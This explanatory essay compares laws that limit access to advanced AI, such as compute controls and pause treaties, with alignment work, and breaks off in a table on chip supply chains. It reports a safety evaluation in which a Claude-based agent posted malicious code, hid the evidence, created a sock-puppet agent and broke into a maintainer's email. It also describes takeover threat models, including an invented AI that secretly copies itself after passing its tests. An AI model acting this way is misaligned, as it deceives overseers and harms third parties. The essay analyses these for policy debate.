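# Regulation that limits access to advanced AI, and how it differs from alignment work

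## What it means to limit access to advanced AI, and how that differs from alignment

Limits on access to advanced AI are rules that keep some or all actors (companies, states, groups or individuals) from obtaining, building or using the most capable AI systems, either for a set time or permanently. Governments have several reasons to want such rules, including military rivalry and the fear that criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The most far-reaching proposals respond to the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will.

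Alignment work is a different, technical approach to the same risk. It tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, so that even a system with the power to take over would not try to.

### How developers make AI, and why some people fear a takeover

Engineers create a modern AI model's behaviour through training, an automated process that uses data to adjust numbers called weights, rather than writing it line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. These researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They stress that nobody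 can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal, or say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. This is a large part of why alignment is hard.

Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Much of the practical difficulty of limiting access comes from this contrast between expensive, visible chips and easily copied files.

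The fear of an AI takeover rests on an argument about goals, which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) traces to earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Having more resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system may gather computers and money and resist a shutdown even if it is merely indifferent to people. Experts disagree about the odds. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, while the majority put the chance lower.

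### Three choices inside one definition

Otto Barten's 2023 essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* defines "AI Regulation" as any solution that can "limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any period of time". The name can be misleading, because AI regulation usually also includes rules on privacy, discrimination and other matters that don't restrict anyone's access. "Access limit" is closer to what Barten describes. The definition leaves lawmakers to decide who is subject to the limit, what it withholds, and how long it lasts.

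A limit on access to advanced AI may cover only some actors, as American export controls on AI chips do when they bar certain foreign buyers. Barten describes this as keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands, and counts among them anyone who would run it without safety measures, whether on purpose or by mistake. On this definition, a pause is a limit that covers everyone, including the leading AI companies. A pause is harder to carry out in practice because it also binds its enforcers, who under a narrower limit can keep the technology and the advantage that comes with it. Each enforcer will want proof that the others have no secret project, so Scher and colleagues make verification (checking that others keep to the agreement) a key part of their proposed treaty.

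"Access to advanced AI" can mean having a copy of the weights, permission to release a model, or use of a model over the internet. It can also mean access to the chips, data and research needed to build one. Barten mainly has hardware and data in mind. Any limit on access also requires a definition of "advanced". Sotala and Yampolskiy relay an objection from Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that nobody has managed to draw the line between narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of them. Treaty proposals avoid this problem by using the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy, which inspectors can measure. Because this proxy applies to training, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep the AI applications they already have but deny everyone the next, more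 capable generation.

Barten's definition covers limits of any duration, though Barten hopes for a global one that lasts as long as necessary. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Most proposed limits are meant to end eventually, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because a broad restriction also gives up the benefits of further development. Unlike a fixed end date, a condition such as "until it is safe" requires someone who can tell whether it is safe, and that judgement depends on the state of alignment research.

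### Acting on actors and acting on systems

| | Access limits | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Actors: who may obtain, build or use AI | Systems: what an AI aims at and how it behaves |
| Who does it | Governments, alone or by treaty, with inspectors | Technical researchers, in AI companies and outside them |
| What success requires | Political will, a measurable line, and a way to catch evasion | Methods that hold for systems more capable than today's, and developers who use them |
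| How it fails | Smuggling, secret projects, states that stay out | Systems that behave well under test and badly afterwards; good methods that developers ignore |
| Can one careless actor undo it? | Yes, if the rule does not reach that actor | Yes, if that actor builds an unaligned system and nothing stops it |

The answer in the last row is yes for both access limits and alignment, though the alignment half is better known. Sotala and Yampolskiy say people often forget that making some AGIs safe is not enough. They argue that a proposal also needs a way to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. One company's alignment method does nothing for a model that another company trains without it. Barten builds on this to argue that access limits matter more than alignment for preventing a takeover.

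But limits also fail to reach some actors. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single non-cooperating nation might be enough for catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next actor caught up. Still, limits are meant to target careless actors, whereas an alignment method reaches them only if they choose to adopt it.

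The evidence on alignment is discouraging but not decisive. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still write inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The argument is that if researchers cannot solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones before superintelligence arrives. This inference is based on the current rate of progress, and it would be weaker if AI systems began to do useful alignment research.

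Some policies combine access limits with alignment work. For example, a government might forbid a company to proceed with a dangerous model until a neutral third party has certified that the model meets clear safety standards. The ban limits access, and the company can get it lifted only by using the results of alignment work. Aligned AI might also help enforce access limits. When a reader objected that even one aligned AGI could detect and block dangerous rivals, Barten replied that only a state could lawfully block people from building AI, but accepted that states might one day use aligned AI to do so.

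### Where the two fit in Carlsmith's scheme

A scheme by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, has room for both approaches. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, places AI systems on a single scale of capability and gives each developer two marks on it. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI that the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range runs up to the most powerful AI that the developer could build and deploy safely. Avoiding disaster means keeping the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three factors that bear on it:

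- **Safety progress** extends the range, and makes it cheaper to reach a given level of capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** tracks both marks and forecasts where the next step in development would put them.
- **Capability restraint** slows, stops or steers development when the next step would leave the range.

Carlsmith's own analogy is an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a rather weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

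Alignment work is part of safety progress, which also includes closing off a system's opportunities to misbehave and making the outside world more resistant to attack. Access limits are one part of capability restraint. In Carlsmith's usage, restraint also includes a company slowing down out of caution, investors withdrawing their money and customers organising a boycott, none of which involves a rule limiting access. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes such individual restraint from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of dealings with one another or with an outside body such as a government. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, but only while the lead lasts. If it leaves the race, the remaining companies continue to create the risk. Access limits are meant to address this problem.

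The two approaches also differ in what they could achieve if they succeeded completely. Carlsmith distinguishes "victory", which means avoiding loss of control while gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI, from "costly non-failure", which means avoiding loss of control but giving up some of those benefits. A permanent limit on everyone could achieve costly non-failure at best, because victory requires someone to bring superintelligence within the safety range, and limiting access doesn't do that by itself.

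The value of each approach depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Carlsmith treats this difficulty as set by nature. The overall chance of survival is then the average of civilisation's chances of coping with each possible level of difficulty, weighted by how likely that level is. Access limits help most if alignment is hard, because researchers would then need more time than competition would otherwise leave them. If alignment is easy, limits mostly delay the benefits. Carlsmith complains that many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard, but rejects the conclusion that the field should all but abandon technical safety work and campaign for restraint. Barten comes close to that conclusion, and would leave alignment largely to industry.

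Developers have different safety ranges, so a careful one may be able to handle a system that a careless one cannot. This is the strongest argument for limiting only some actors. But the regulator must be able to tell which developers are careful, so a selective limit depends more on risk evaluation than a general one does.

### An older classification, and four proposals

Writers on AI risk distinguished rules for people from designs for machines well before today's AI industry existed. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey sorts proposals into three categories: proposals for society, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and internal constraints, which make an AI safe by design. The proposals for society include doing nothing, giving AI a place in law and the economy, and enhancing human abilities. Access limits appear in two branches of this category, "regulate research" and "relinquish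 technology".

Access limits restrict people's access to an AI system, which distinguishes them from external constraints on the system itself, though the two can look similar. The standard example of an external constraint is confinement, or "boxing", in which developers run a powerful AI inside a closed environment and restrict its contact with the outside. Carlsmith would classify confinement as safety progress.

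Three of the survey's proposals and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose are easy to classify by whose access they limit, to what, and for how long.

| Proposal | Who is limited | What the rule withholds | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Posner's federal review board | Scientists whose projects the board finds an undue risk to human survival | Permission to carry out the project | Open-ended |
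| Grant Wilson's treaty | Researchers in the states that sign | Research that raises "a reasonable level of concern" among experts | Temporary, where it amounts to a ban |
| Anthony Berglas's hardware ban | Everyone | AGI research and powerful processors, including existing ones | Open-ended |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Everyone | Training above a set amount of computation, and some research | Until superintelligence can be built safely |

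Posner's board is the most selective of the four because it would judge projects one at a time. Berglas's ban is the most sweeping, but Berglas no longer believes that hardware can be restricted effectively. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation but were unsure which form would work best. They dismissed relinquishment as unworkable, arguing that no society has ever permanently given up a general, multi-purpose technology. That objection applies to permanent limits on everyone, but it is weaker against a universal treaty that names a condition for ending. If that condition were never met, the treaty would also be permanent in practice.

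The survey's other main doubt has held up less well. In 2015 it cited several writers who thought that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. But frontier models, the most capable of their time, have needed thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues argue that verification is workable for this reason.

### Laws that regulate AI without limiting access

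The first American state laws on frontier models fail Barten's test. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

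New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it differs from the Californian law mainly in its shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, interprets the two laws as requiring identical frameworks and transparency reports. The legislature's declared intent is "to create more transparency" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

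One provision in New York comes close to limiting access. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the amended act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. A strict reader of Barten might call this an access limit, because a company that has not filed may not lawfully proceed. But the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, which gives officials no technical ground for refusing anyone, so the requirement works like a register of companies rather than a licence. The state does intend to enforce the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up a dedicated enforcement team in November 2026.

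In Carlsmith's terms, both laws make part of risk evaluation compulsory. This helps somewhat with limiting access, because a government that wanted to stop a dangerous project would first have to know that it existed and what its developer thought of the risks. But neither law sets a level of capability or danger at which a developer must stop. New York requires a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but this requirement does not oblige the company to withdraw the model.

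## The argument that access limits are the main lever against takeover

In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Barten bases the case for access limits on the number of people who might one day build dangerous AI. A takeover needs only one system that is both powerful and unaligned, whoever builds it. Barten calls this the "evolutionary" nature of the problem, and argues that someone will eventually give a powerful AI an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Barten borrows a remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous might as well use a sponge. Like a sponge, a harmless AI does not stop anyone else from building a harmful one.

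### The premises, and which of them are bets

Barten's argument runs roughly as follows, though Barten doesn't number the steps. A "pivotal act" is an action by an aligned AI that makes it impossible for anyone to build an unaligned rival.

| | Step | Logic or bet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who builds a powerful enough unaligned AI, at any time, could cause a takeover | A bet on what AI will be able to do |
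| 2 | One aligned AI does not, merely by existing, stop others from building an unaligned one | Logic |
| 3 | Unless something prevents it, someone eventually will build one | A bet, though a safer one over longer periods |
| 4 | Safety therefore needs a pivotal act, a world where defence beats attack, or lasting access limits | Logic, if the list is complete |
| 5 | Attack will probably beat defence | A bet |
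| 6 | Good enough access limits are likelier than alignment in time followed by a successful pivotal act | A bet |
| 7 | People who want to prevent a takeover should therefore put access limits ahead of alignment | Logic, with one more assumption about where effort does most good |

Barten concedes that the list of three routes to safety may be incomplete and that the routes overlap. Barten calls the ranking of the three a "personal bet" and gives no figures for it.

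Access limits are hard to compare with a pivotal act because both depend on several steps succeeding. For a pivotal act, researchers must solve alignment before anyone builds an AI capable of takeover, and the aligned AI must then act successfully. The chance of both is lower than the chance of either alone. For access limits, governments must agree on them, make them tight enough, and keep them up for as long as the danger lasts. If each of these steps had a 60% chance of success given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 22%.

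The final step also needs more support than a ranking of routes by their likelihood of success. The best use of one more researcher or campaigner depends on how much that person could change the odds, and a route can be likely to succeed without extra help. Barten partly fills this gap by suggesting that industry can look after alignment. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems do what customers want, but no commercial reason to keep themselves out of the market. However, the alignment that sells products may not be the kind that prevents takeovers.

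Barten concludes from this argument that even if researchers solved alignment, governments would need to keep limiting access, because careless actors could still run a superintelligence without the safety measures. Solving alignment would hardly change the rules, except for the few companies that regulators judged safe. Barten adds that a regime able to shut out almost everyone could also shut out the leading companies, which would amount to a pause. If governments could maintain the pause, they would prevent a takeover without anyone solving alignment.

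That last claim is true almost by definition, because AI that nobody can build cannot take over. Most of the difficulty is in continuing to stop everyone from building it. Going from "almost everyone" to "everyone" is also a bigger step than Barten suggests, because a pause also applies to those who enforce it.

The argument therefore supports strong and lasting limits, but offers little reason for weaker rules such as the state laws in California and New York. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* makes a similar distinction. It favours an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, and argues that light-touch rules could do little directly to reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime.

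### Pivotal acts

In Yudkowsky's toy example of a pivotal act, an aligned AI melts all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI). In a later version, the AI subtly alters the chips so that nobody can use them to create AGI. Barten points out that the AI might have to keep doing this indefinitely, to every new kind of hardware that could run AI.

In 2023, Barten observed that the idea had gone out of fashion and that the leading AI companies, think tanks and governments were thinking about non-proliferation and regulation instead. This matters because aligning the first superintelligence prevents later takeovers only if it acts against its rivals. If nobody intends it to, Barten reasons, aligning it could bring great economic benefits but would not reduce the risk of extinction.

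Commenters on the LessWrong essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* disagreed about the purpose of a pivotal act. One called the idea "borderline insanity" because it seemed to require a nearly infallible superintelligence and to give that system immense power on its first day. A commenter whom Barten addresses as Oliver replied that Yudkowsky had introduced the term for a different purpose, to make people specify how they would use an early AGI to end the period of acute danger instead of leaving the question to the AI. Oliver added that the task should be as small as possible, so that developers could assign it to a system they had not fully aligned.

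If Oliver is right, Barten may have set the bar for a pivotal act too high, since a narrow task might need much less than a full solution to alignment. But none of the commenters could name an act that was both small enough to be safe and large enough to work. One of them noted that melting every GPU doesn't qualify, because aligning a system that builds the necessary nanobots would be too hard. The critic also worried that AI might for a long time, possibly forever, be capable enough to kill people but not to save them.

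Even a pivotal act that worked would also face a political objection, because a company that disabled everyone else's computers would be forcing a decision on all of humanity. Barten accepts that a pivotal act would be illegal, and describes one carried out by a state as an extreme form of regulation. A pivotal act and a universal access limit could therefore have much the same effect on a would-be developer, and differ mainly in whether whoever imposed them had the authority to do so.

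### A calculation with twenty actors

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of actors matters so much to Barten. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty actors each have a 5% chance of causing a takeover, that these risks are independent, and that nobody can defend against a takeover attempt. Each actor has a 95% chance of causing no takeover, so the chance that all twenty cause none is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the chance of a takeover is about 64%. In general, the risk from *N* actors with a risk of *p* each is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

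| Situation | Overall risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| Twenty actors with a 5% risk each | 64% |
| The same, but one actor is perfectly safe | 62% |
| Only two actors, with a 5% risk each | 10% |
| Twenty actors, each ten times safer (0.5%) | 10% |
| Only two actors, each ten times safer | 1% |

As Barten points out, perfect alignment at one company barely changes the total risk. But making all twenty actors ten times safer reduces the risk as much as removing eighteen of them, so alignment helps as much as access limits if it reaches everyone. The weakness Barten found is in how alignment methods spread, and a law requiring every developer to use a proven method would partly fix it.

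Both approaches reduce risk less when some actors evade them. If eighteen of the twenty actors adopted the safer method and two ignored it, the overall risk would be about 18% instead of 10%. If a limit left two licensed actors but one secret project escaped it, the risk would be about 14%. A project already breaking the law seems likely to be more reckless than the others, and if its risk alone were 20%, the total would reach 28%.

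The assumption of independence favours access limits, but developers copy one another's methods, so their systems may share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, where either all twenty systems would attempt a takeover or none would, the overall risk is 5% however many actors there are. Cutting the number to two then doesn't reduce the risk, while a tenfold improvement in alignment reduces it to 0.5%. The truth is presumably between independence and this extreme, because careless mistakes vary from one actor to the next, but a flaw in the standard training method would affect everyone who uses it.

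But if each of the two remaining actors ran a 5% risk every year instead of once, the total risk would climb back to 64% after ten years. This is why Barten wants limits that last. Small annual risks also add up with alignment, unless methods keep improving as AI becomes more powerful.

### Whether attack beats defence

The example also left out defence. If other people's aligned AI defeated four out of five takeover attempts, each of the twenty actors would pose an effective risk of 1%, and the overall risk would fall from 64% to 18%. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders.

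*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours attack, partly because defenders have to protect every weak point while an attacker needs to find only one. An engineered virus, for example, spreads while scientists are still working on a treatment. A browser that receives frequent updates can recover quickly when a flaw is discovered, but operators are slow to patch the software that runs power stations and other critical infrastructure. The paper recommends that governments let tools that favour defence spread widely and restrict those that favour catastrophic attack.

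Other evidence on the balance between attack and defence is less one-sided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But the report treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question, partly because attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find software flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker advantage and nine for a defender advantage. The arguments may not be equally strong, but an even split makes it look premature to presume that attack generally has the advantage.

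These works mostly deal with people who use AI as a weapon. In a follow-up, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Barten and Sammy Martin considered an AI that attempts a takeover itself. They asked whether AI that obeys its owners could stop a hostile AI of similar power, and they considered two kinds of takeover. In one, an AI gains trust and resources over a long period after its release, and strikes when it is ready. In the other, a less capable AI breaks out during or shortly after development and attempts a "blitz" through existing weaknesses in computer or weapon systems. Such an AI might act despite poor odds because it expects its developer to replace it within months.

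Barten and Martin's most distinctive argument is that defensive AI has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and hire people to do its work, but a defensive AI that did the same would make its owners criminals. However, a defender can count on lawful funds, public credibility and help from the authorities. Governments could also loosen the rules by giving defensive AI the powers of a police force or an army, though Barten and Martin warn that the looser rules might themselves threaten citizens.

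The legal argument is strongest before a dangerous system is running. A government with enough political support can already shut down an AI project without advanced AI. Without that support, shutting down a lawful project is illegal, however capable and well aligned the defender's AI is. This supports Barten's view that law comes first.

Barten and Martin favour a "Swiss cheese" defence against a hostile AI that is already running, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's gaps. They imagine a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 that passes its alignment tests and then secretly plants copies of itself in neighbouring systems. Network security and outside monitoring detect the pattern, and the operators shut the AI down. The scenario illustrates how the layers are meant to work, but because its outcome is invented, it isn't evidence that they would succeed.

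Barten and Martin also state a limit on this kind of defence, which they call the single domain theorem. If attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the entire defence fails. The logic is hard to dispute, but its practical importance depends on which domains are sufficient. They suggest that an extremely deadly bioweapon might plausibly be enough. Yet an AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, so killing the people who provide them would not by itself give it lasting control. Threatening to use the weapon might work better, if people believed the threat and gave in.

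They speculatively estimate that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber operations, while the balance in physical defence depends on the context. Large-scale persuasion might also favour attackers, but they are unsure. They judge the overall balance to be uncertain, a noticeably weaker position than Barten's bet in 2023 that attack would win. They add that if defensive AI could shift the balance decisively, the world might depend less on pauses and other measures that need global coordination.

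The follow-up also identifies a danger that aligning an AI to its owner's wishes cannot remove. Some owners may want their AI to take over, perhaps because they think a society run by AI would be better or because they fear that an adversary will do so first. An AI that faithfully does what such an owner wants is aligned in the usual sense but still dangerous to everyone else. Limits on who may have the most powerful systems can address this danger by keeping those systems from such owners.

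### The reply from a large head start

In a reply to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, one LessWrong commenter rejected Barten's picture of a world in which aligned AI cannot protect itself from later rivals. The commenter argued that this picture depends on "profound alignment failures", which would mean the AI isn't really aligned. In the commenter's view, an AI that people could trust to do research and run industry and security forces would push technology as far as it can go, and could build an enormous industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A later rival might match its technology but would have only a tiny fraction of its resources.

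The commenter went through the usual examples of attack beating defence and argued that great wealth reverses each one:

- Physical barriers, detection and sterilisation could block biological weapons completely.
- A rich defender could probably find any software flaw that a poor attacker could find, and fix it first.
- Millions of interceptors for each incoming missile could defeat a nuclear attack.
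- If physics allowed some weapon that no wealth could stop, the larger civilisation would discover it first and could safely enforce a ban on it.

The commenter's view implies that a ban after AGI arrives is needed almost entirely because of alignment failures. Barten, by contrast, holds that access limits would be nearly as necessary even if alignment were solved.

Barten made two objections. The first was that an aligned AI must answer to people, who may not want it to build an industrial empire in space. Many would find such an AI frightening and alien, even if experts assured them that it shared their values, and would rather restrict it than expand it. Persuading them would take a long time, if it were possible at all, and any plan that claims to be democratic would have to wait for them. The second was that an AI powerful enough to take over the world might not be able to build a large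 industrial base in space. If AI can take over well before it can build that base, there will be a period when attack is possible but the promised defence doesn't yet exist.

The commenter responded to the point about public consent by arguing that waiting would also carry risks. Growth this fast could let one country safely disarm its rivals, which would undermine nuclear deterrence. Countries would then have to choose between trusting a deal with their rivals to hold back and expanding quickly themselves. If they couldn't make a deal work, every remaining option would look frightening and abrupt, so the public's reluctance might not decide the matter.

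The head start seems the weakest part of the reply. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind if the United States stopped alone. A lead of that size could become insurmountable only if AI multiplied its owner's resources extremely fast. Theft could also erase it overnight. This is a central worry of Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that China could steal a superintelligence while its developers were still rapidly improving it. The developers could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going wrong.

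Access limits might help here, because keeping chips and weights from rivals is one way to preserve a lead. Barten allows for this, noting that some kinds of regulation could make defence more likely to win. If so, the two sides disagree partly about how long the limits must last. The commenter needs them only until an aligned AI is far enough ahead, while Barten expects to need them indefinitely for anyone regulators have not judged safe. Barten does not object to companies building AGI that they can show to be safe, so even under Barten's plan, regulators would need evidence about alignment to decide who may go ahead.

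Existing evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody knows whether the first system able to take over will be aligned, how long its lead will be, or how soon it could defend everyone else. Barten's case for lasting limits is much stronger if the lead is short or people won't allow the expansion. But if the lead is long and the system is aligned, a permanent ban would give up a great deal for little extra safety, and enforcing it would create other dangers, including surveillance and the entrenchment of whoever controls the enforcement.

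### Research as a route to regulation

The same commenter argued that alignment research may be what makes strict regulation politically possible. They saw doubt about the size of the misalignment risk as the biggest barrier to a ban, so research that demonstrated a high risk, if there is one, would be "perhaps the most leveraged possible tool" for changing the political situation. If so, part of alignment work would be a means to access limits, which would undermine Barten's advice to put one ahead of the other.

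Barten disagreed, citing experience in the public debate. Barten said that most people readily believe an AI might not share their aims, but find it hard to believe that one could soon become powerful enough to take over, and that alignment research doesn't address this doubt. The commenter replied that AI's growing power would soon be obvious, but would strengthen both the desire to get AI first and the fear of disaster, and that people tend to act on the desire when the two conflict. As evidence, the commenter cited the tone of hearings in Congress and the rejection of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

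More than three years later, there is a public demonstration of misalignment. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that Christiano gave in a lecture, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is the kind of result the commenter had in mind, and it is much easier to explain to a legislator than a theoretical argument about goals.

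So far, such evidence has not led to anything like the limits Barten wants, at least in California and New York state law. Even supporters of a slower course tend to assume more resolve than governments have shown. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a road map by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a wish list in which America has "some extra foresight and determination". Barten's bet that governments would coordinate assumed that public awareness would keep growing. Awareness may be necessary, but it has to overcome both disbelief and the wish to win the race.

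### Christiano's estimates for the next three years

The sooner a takeover becomes possible, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, and the less time governments have to agree on limits. Christiano previously headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His recent estimates are high for someone with so much inside experience, but they are one person's judgements rather than measurements.

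Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, listed for 9–11 November in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026), by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped governments would slow development and so lower the risk, but thought it would remain exceptionally high even then.

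A few days later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano stressed this was a private view, not the board's. Christiano thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions, and saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

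The one-year and three-year figures are compatible. A constant risk of about 21% a year would give an even chance over three years, and Christiano thinks much of the risk comes after the first year. More important here than the exact numbers, Christiano expects slowing down instead of racing to reduce the risk substantially, which fits Barten's emphasis on limits. Christiano is also doubtful about alignment. In Patel's summary of the interview, no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving.

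But Christiano's immediate proposal is for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, rather than for a global ban. Securing them would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. Without better security, if a company later slowed down for safety, a less careful rival might race ahead using its stolen models or methods. Christiano admits that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

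## Chips and cloud computing: who may buy or rent them

Governments that want to limit access to AI have mostly started with chips, which nobody can copy the way a thief can copy the algorithms that Christiano wants companies to protect.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models:

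- Outsiders can detect it. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
- Sellers can withhold it. A chip is a physical object, and a company that cannot buy or rent one has to go without.
- Officials can count it. Computing power is easy to measure, report and check.
- Few firms make it. A small number of companies dominate chip design, the factories and the most advanced machines inside the factories.

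A law needs a measurable threshold, and chips can be counted. Few companies supply them, so a government has only those few to persuade or compel. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use control over compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer chips towards uses they favour, and stop projects that break the rules. The co-authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated.

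Compute controls limit the training of AI models much more effectively than their use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Scher and colleagues. A rule that keeps a group from buying 10,000 chips can stop it from building such a model, but not from running one it has downloaded or stolen. Some specialised systems have also become impressively capable with far less compute than frontier models, so a dangerous one might need too few chips for anyone to notice.

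### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

Several companies are involved in making and supplying an AI chip, and each can refuse to deal with the next. The chain starts with the makers of lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch company ASML supplies. A factory can still make AI chips without them, but doing so is harder and more expensive.

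The United States has some power over foreign suppliers because its foreign direct product rule extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added to the rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The next company in the supply chain is the foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. A foundry can refuse to make a designer's chips, but the designer may hide who they are for. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* mentions that the Ascend 910C, the best chip available from China's Huawei, is believed to have come illicitly from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. American rules now require foundries to presume that an advanced chip is for a data centre, and so needs a licence, unless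 they can show otherwise. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and Barnett notes that only a handful of companies supply it.

Finished chips go to server makers and then to data centres. There are far more buyers than foundries. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold.

Many users of AI chips rent computing time from a cloud provider instead of buying the chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cloud provider can refuse a customer or cut one off at any time, whereas Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, cannot take back a chip it has sold.

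| Stage | Who can refuse whom | American law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Toolmakers can refuse chip factories | Export controls in force; a Senate bill would compel allies to match them |
| Fabrication | Foundries can refuse chip designers | Checks on designers in force, and stricter since 19 November |
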